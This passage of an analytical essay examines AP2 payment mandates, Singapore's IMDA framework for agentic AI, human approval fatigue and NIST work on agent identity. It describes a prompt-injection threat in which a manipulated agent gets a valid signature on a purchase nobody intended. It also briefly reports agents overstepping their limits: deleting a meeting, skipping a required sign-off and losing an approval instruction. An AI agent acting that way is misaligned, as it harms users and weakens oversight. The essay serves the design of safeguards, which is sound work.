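AP2 is still closer to a specification than a working payment system. *Beyond the Mandate* (Aviv, Gandh and colleagues, 2026) found no complete public deployment to test. The August version of the Universal Commerce Protocol, a wider shopping standard that AP2 plugs into, treats mandates as an optional extension that works only if both the shop and the agent's platform support it. PYMNTS reported in April that FIDO's working group is developing AP2 alongside Verifiable Intent, a framework from Mastercard. PYMNTS's *The Alphabet Soup of Agentic Standards* (2026) advises merchants not to wait for a single winning protocol, because there probably won't be one.

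Consumer demand is also uncertain. *Mastercard and Visa want AI bots at checkout* (Sataua, 2026) describes payment companies competing to shape AI shopping while consumers hesitate to let agents spend their money. Shoppers who insist on approving each purchase will have less use for open mandates, which are the riskier kind.

Aviv and colleagues had no deployment to test, so they built their own test system. They catalogued 48 threats to version 0.2, rated eight of them High and demonstrated attacks that covered all eight. In the threat closest to Dana's case, someone manipulates what the agent reads before anybody signs, for example through prompt injection, and a valid signature ends up on a purchase the user didn't intend.

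They scored this threat by averaging a conventional severity score (8.3) with a score for features peculiar to agents (6.5), then multiplying by 0.97 because nobody has yet seen the attack in real use:

(8.3 + 6.5)/2 × 0.97 ≈ 7.2

A High rating begins at 7.0. The agent score is the sum of ten judgements, each scored 0, 0.5 or 1, and lowering one of them by half a point would reduce the result to 6.9, which is Medium. The working attacks are therefore better evidence than the count of eight.

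AP2's designers had already assumed that they could not prevent prompt injection, so they treat every language model in the system as a potential attacker and rely on the signed limits to cap the damage. But those limits may not prevent a duplicate purchase. Dana allowed two shops, and a faulty agent might sign a purchase at each. Both shops would see a valid mandate, and she would end up with two pairs for about $230. The specification forbids the agent to do this, but it states only that payment companies "MAY" reject overlapping mandates. Since AP2 is designed on the assumption that the agent can't be trusted, payment companies should be required to reject them.

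A user may sign a mandate that names a marketplace, which then passes the order to a seller the user has never heard of. If the goods are wrong, the record would identify the marketplace but not necessarily the business that supplied them.

### The danger of signing a broad mandate

Signed mandates could leave some users worse off. A shop that now has only an order from an account would also have the customer's signature, and a broad mandate covers many purchases she wouldn't want. The agent drafts the mandate, and she may approve it as quickly as the programmers who choose "Always Allow". PYMNTS's *Legal Context Protocol Logs the Terms AI Agents Accept* (2026) gives the example of a customer who asks an agent to book a vacation for under $3,000. She has approved only a budget, but a bank could read her signature as approval of every choice the agent makes within it.

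Banks have made this kind of argument before. After Britain made bank cards more secure by adding chips and PINs, honest customers had a harder time convincing their banks that they hadn't made a payment. Some who reported fraud had trouble getting refunds because their banks took a correct PIN as a sign that the customer had made the payment or been careless.

Defenders of mandates can reply that users are hardly safer without them. Dana gave her agent authority either way, and the shop would probably have won even without a mandate. Her mandate capped the price at $119.99 and would have proved her case if the agent had exceeded that. Users can also sign narrow mandates that expire quickly, such as the documentation's sample, which lasts one hour. Mandates therefore help with purchases outside the limits, but not with unwanted purchases inside them, and a broader mandate allows more of those.

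The card networks could fix much of this in their dispute rules. They could accept a mandate as proof of the limits the user set, but not as consent to unusual terms she never saw, such as a ban on returns. A shop that wanted to rely on such a term would have to show it to her first, which AP2 already allows. The Legal Context Protocol, a new open standard, also requires a person to approve higher-risk choices before they go ahead, and it records the terms an agent accepts. If a ban on returns counted as higher-risk, Dana would have received a message on Wednesday and had a chance to notice the width.

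## Assigning duties inside an organisation: Singapore's framework for AI agents

Dana could set her shopping agent's limits and check its purchases herself. In a company, different people do these jobs, and it is easy to leave one unassigned. At Amazon, for instance, no software seems to have enforced the second sign-off that Kiro's engineers skipped. Singapore's government has published advice on how a company should assign such duties.

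Josephine Teo, Singapore's minister for digital development and information, launched the framework at Davos on 22 January 2026. According to her ministry's announcement, *Singapore Launches New Model AI Governance Framework for Agentic AI* (MDDI, 2026), it was the first framework in the world with a comprehensive guide for companies that deploy agents. IMDA, the government agency that wrote the framework, published the current version, *Model AI Governance Framework for Agentic AI* (version 1.5, 2026), in May after hearing from more than 60 companies.

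### Limits, people, controls and users

The framework has four parts, which deal with limits on the agent, accountable people, technical controls and the duties of users.

IMDA distinguishes what an agent's tools and permissions let it do from how much it decides for itself. A company should restrict both before the agent starts, depending on how likely a mistake is, how much harm it could do and whether anyone could undo it. IMDA contrasts an agent that schedules meetings, whose mistakes are easy to reverse, with one that emails outsiders. Dana's agent did both when it deleted the meeting, because the deletion sent the client a cancellation notice.

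Dayos, a software company in one of IMDA's case studies, sorted its internal IT requests by severity, reversibility and whether a person could realistically review each step. Its agent handles 60% of requests, including password resets, without an engineer. For another 30%, it diagnoses the problem but needs an engineer's approval to fix it. It doesn't work on the remaining 10%, such as changes to live systems. Dayos counts requests for access among the fully reversible ones, which is doubtful, because someone who has read a file may remember its contents after the company withdraws access.

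IMDA suggests that a company divide responsibility for its AI agents among four groups of people. Senior leaders decide what the company will use agents for and which data the agents may access. Product teams build, test and monitor the agents. Security teams set the basic protections and look for weaknesses. Employees who use the agents attend training, follow the company's policies and report faults.

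IMDA prefers technical controls enforced by software to instructions in a prompt. If an agent must not use a tool, the company should block the call instead of relying on a prompt to prevent it. In its advice on OpenClaw, IMDA warns that an agent can lose an instruction to wait for approval, as Summer Yue's agent did. IMDA also recommends that companies test whole tasks repeatedly, introduce agents gradually and keep logs that nobody can delete.

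Users should know that they are dealing with an agent, what it may do and whom to contact if it goes wrong. Employees also need enough practice to do the work when the agent is unavailable. IMDA says a company might also ask users to double-check all the information an agent gives them. This suggestion is less convincing, because the tribunal in the Air Canada case thought it unreasonable to expect such checking of a customer.

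### Duties along the supply chain

IMDA holds the deployer accountable for what its agent does. It recognises that model developers, tool providers and others affect the result, but its framework places no duties directly on them. The deployer has to use contracts to get what it needs from them, such as security guarantees, keys with narrow permissions or a log of tool calls. If a supplier won't provide these, the deployer should consider building its own alternative or giving the agent less to do.

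This suits a bank better than a small firm like PocketOS, which could hardly have renegotiated its terms with Railway or Anthropic. The fallback might still have helped. If PocketOS had asked Railway for a token that could change only domains and learned that none existed, it would have had a reason to keep the broader token away from its agent.

### A shop whose agent issues refunds

Suppose a Singapore shop sells lamps online and receives about 60 refund requests a day. It buys an agent from a software company to deal with them, and a payment company sends the money. IMDA doesn't prescribe job titles or amounts, but the shop could apply its advice like this:

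| Question | Person | Arrangement |
|---|---|---|
| Who sets the limit? | The finance director | The agent may refund up to S$100 per order and S$3,000 a day |
| Who enforces it? | The product manager | The payment tool rejects anything larger, whatever the model has decided |
| Who approves exceptions? | The head of customer service, or a deputy | If neither responds, the refund waits |
| Who reads the logs? | A security analyst and an accountant | The analyst checks alerts daily, and the accountant checks a sample of refunds each week |
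| Who can stop the agent? | Any of these people, or the shift supervisor | One switch revokes the agent's credential |

The finance director has to word the limit so that it applies per order. If it applied per refund, the agent could pay S$270 for one lamp in three refunds of S$90, and the payment tool would allow every call. Without the daily limit, someone who tricked the agent into issuing false refunds on 500 orders could cause a loss of up to S$50,000. Terminal 3, another company in IMDA's case studies, uses a similar cap for its payroll agent. Its HR director issues a credential for each month's run that sets the maximum total the agent may transfer, and hardware blocks anything above it.

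IMDA is least clear about who can stop an agent. It recommends ways to take agents offline and alerts that halt them, but none of its lists of team duties expressly includes the power to stop one. The shop should give that power to a junior employee who is on duty, because a needless pause would only make some customers wait a few hours for their money.

### If a company ignores the framework

Compliance with the framework is voluntary, but companies remain legally accountable for their agents' actions, according to Conventus Law's *Singapore Introduces New Model AI Governance Framework For Agentic AI*.

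Members of parliament have repeatedly asked when that might change. In May, Sylvia Lim asked what would trigger enforceable standards for high-risk sectors, and MDDI (2026) named no trigger. In July, MDDI (2026) told another member that existing laws already address many AI risks. When a third member asked in August what standard of care deployers owe, MDDI (2026) described the framework and referred him to the July answer. In October, a minister said the government was reviewing how to strengthen its existing rules for agents (Tan, 2026, *Existing guidelines apply to agentic AI risks; government reviewing safeguards*).

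Someone who sued the shop for negligence might still cite the framework as evidence of what a careful company does. The shop would reply that the framework sets no standard, because it is voluntary and much of it covers only what companies should "consider".

Banks have less freedom. Singapore's central bank issued AI guidelines for all financial institutions on 7 October, and they take effect a year later, according to Xinhua's *Singapore issues AI risk-management guidelines for financial institutions* (2026). CNA's *Financial institutions remain accountable for third-party AI under new MAS guidelines* (2026) reports that the guidelines make an institution accountable for AI that other companies supply. These are also only guidelines, but the central bank supervises the institutions that have to follow them.

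### How often people approve

In May, MDDI said that companies should not allow high-stakes or irreversible actions without human review. IMDA knows that reviewers tire and come to trust a system that has worked before. The available evidence suggests this problem is severe.

Anthropic's coding agent, Claude Code, long asked users for permission by default before running a command or changing a file. Users approve 97% of these requests, according to Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026). Most of the requests are probably safe, so the high approval rate alone doesn't prove that users are careless.

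Anthropic hired 1,053 testers through a research firm to do coding work in a test environment. They knew they were being evaluated but not what the study measured. Partway through each session, Anthropic replaced the text of one permission request with a clearly dangerous command. Only 143 testers (13.6%) refused it, whereas an automated check blocked 937 of the same commands (89%). Testers refused about 17% of the dangerous commands that appeared early in a session and about 5% of those that appeared after 50 or more requests. They caught only six commands that the automated check missed, so using both would have stopped 943, or 89.6%.

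Anthropic was testing its own product, and it published these results when it made the automated check the default for most of its subscribers. The testers also had nothing of their own to lose, so an engineer working on her company's live database would probably be more careful. But even if she were four times as likely as the testers to refuse a dangerous command, she would still approve nearly half of them.

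The automated check also shifts some role-responsibility from the user to Anthropic, because Anthropic's software approves commands that the user would otherwise have had a chance to refuse. The company still advises people to review high-stakes changes to live systems themselves.

Automation may also make people feel less responsible for the result. In *Automation Technology and Sense of Control* (Berberian et al., 2012), participants supervised a simulated aircraft at different levels of automation. People tend to perceive less time between an action and its effect when they feel they caused the effect. This tendency weakened as automation increased, which suggests that participants felt less like the cause of what happened.

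Köbis, Rahwan and colleagues (2025), in *Delegation to artificial intelligence can increase dishonest behaviour*, paid people according to the die rolls they reported. About 95% were honest when they reported the rolls themselves. When a machine reported the rolls and people chose its goal on a scale from accuracy to profit, only 12 to 16% were honest. The experiment didn't measure how people felt, and neither study asked people to approve an agent's requests. Still, a person who has only clicked "approve" may well feel that the agent made the decision.

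### The moral crumple zone

Other people may still hold that person fully responsible. The anthropologist Madeleine Elish coined the term "moral crumple zone" for someone in this position, after the part of a car that absorbs the force of a crash to protect the people inside. The person with little control takes the blame, which protects the system and the organisations behind it.

One of her cases is the partial meltdown at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant in 1979. A valve had stuck open, but the operators thought it was closed because of a light on the control panel, which showed only that the system had sent the signal to close it. Much of the blame fell on the operators, although the panel's designers had given them bad information.

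The shop's head of customer service could end up in the same position. Suppose the agent misplaces a decimal point and asks her to approve a refund of S$4,800 for a S$480 lamp. The screen shows the refund but not the price of the lamp, and she approves it. The log contains her name, and she could have refused, so she seems the obvious person to blame. But the product manager designed a screen that hid the mistake, and should have foreseen that a busy reviewer would miss it.

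A log can protect the reviewer if it records what she saw and how many requests she had already handled that day. IMDA recommends tracking how quickly reviewers respond, since very short times can indicate fatigue. The shop could use a three-second approval as evidence against her, but the same figure could help her show that the shop had known for months that nobody was reading the requests.

### When approval can work

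Defenders of human approval can reply that Claude Code's users faced far too many requests, many of them about technical commands. On this view, approval works if requests are rare, give the reviewer the right information and cover only actions that are hard to undo. IMDA largely agrees, recommending short, clear requests that explain the risk, and written reasons for high-risk decisions.

Anthropic's figures partly support this reply. Users reject 39% of the plans that Claude Code proposes, compared with 3% of individual permission requests. A plan is easier to judge because it describes what the agent is trying to do. But users may reject plans for reasons of taste, so the 39% doesn't show that they would catch a dangerous one. Making approval requests rare isn't enough, because testers approved about five in six dangerous commands even early in a session. The information people see probably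 matters more than how often they are asked.

For the shop, that means showing the reviewer the price of the lamp, any earlier refunds on the order and the amount the agent proposes to refund. Ordinary software should take these figures from the shop's records. If the agent wrote the summary, it could repeat the mistake the reviewer was supposed to catch.

Keeping human reviews rare also conflicts with IMDA's own list of irreversible actions, which includes making payments. Taken literally, the list would require a person to review all 60 refunds a day, which would take five hours at five minutes each. If six of them exceed the agent's limit, reviewing only those takes half an hour. The shop could make the other 54 easier to undo by waiting a day before sending the money, much as Railway now delays deletions. The accountant could then cancel a suspicious refund without approving every ordinary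 one.

The shop also needs to know whether its reviewer is paying attention. IMDA suggests tracking how often reviewers reject or change what the agent proposes, because a low rate may mean that they approve everything. A low rate may also mean that the agent makes few errors. If each request has a 2% chance of being wrong, there is about a 13% chance (0.98¹⁰⁰) that 100 requests contain no errors, in which case even a perfect reviewer would reject nothing. Planting a few false requests, as Anthropic's study did, would be a better test.

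### Identifying the agent

The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) has begun with the narrower problem of how a service can tell which agent is acting and for whom. *Accelerating the Adoption of Software and AI Agent Identity and Authorization* (Booth, Fisher and colleagues, 2026) proposed a project on this in February and drew more than 600 formal responses, according to Galluzzo's *Advancing Standards for Agent Identity* (2026). NIST's *Back to the Future* argues that each agent needs its own identifier and credentials, tied to the user or system operating it. It also recommends tokens that work only for a sender who holds a matching key. The PocketOS agent could not have used such a token without also finding the key. IMDA asks for similar identities but also covers who inside a company should limit and watch the agent. NIST's approach is easier to enforce, because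 software can check a key but not whether a manager is "meaningfully" accountable. It is also less advanced, since NCCoE is still inviting comments on the project's scope on its page, *Software and SI Agent Identity and Authorization*.

Singapore is also working on ways to identify agents. *Don’t give AI agents your financial accounts login details* (Goh, 2026) reports that the country's central bank said in November it would develop a "know your agent" protocol for financial institutions. AsiaOne's *Who answers for AI agents?* (2026) reports that a member of parliament has proposed a national registry of agents, which the government has not adopted. The government's technology agency is building an internal register that links each public agency's agents to the officers responsible for them. A public version might have given Scott Shambaugh the name of someone to contact, but a register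 entry cannot show whether the listed officer has the time, information and authority to control the agent.
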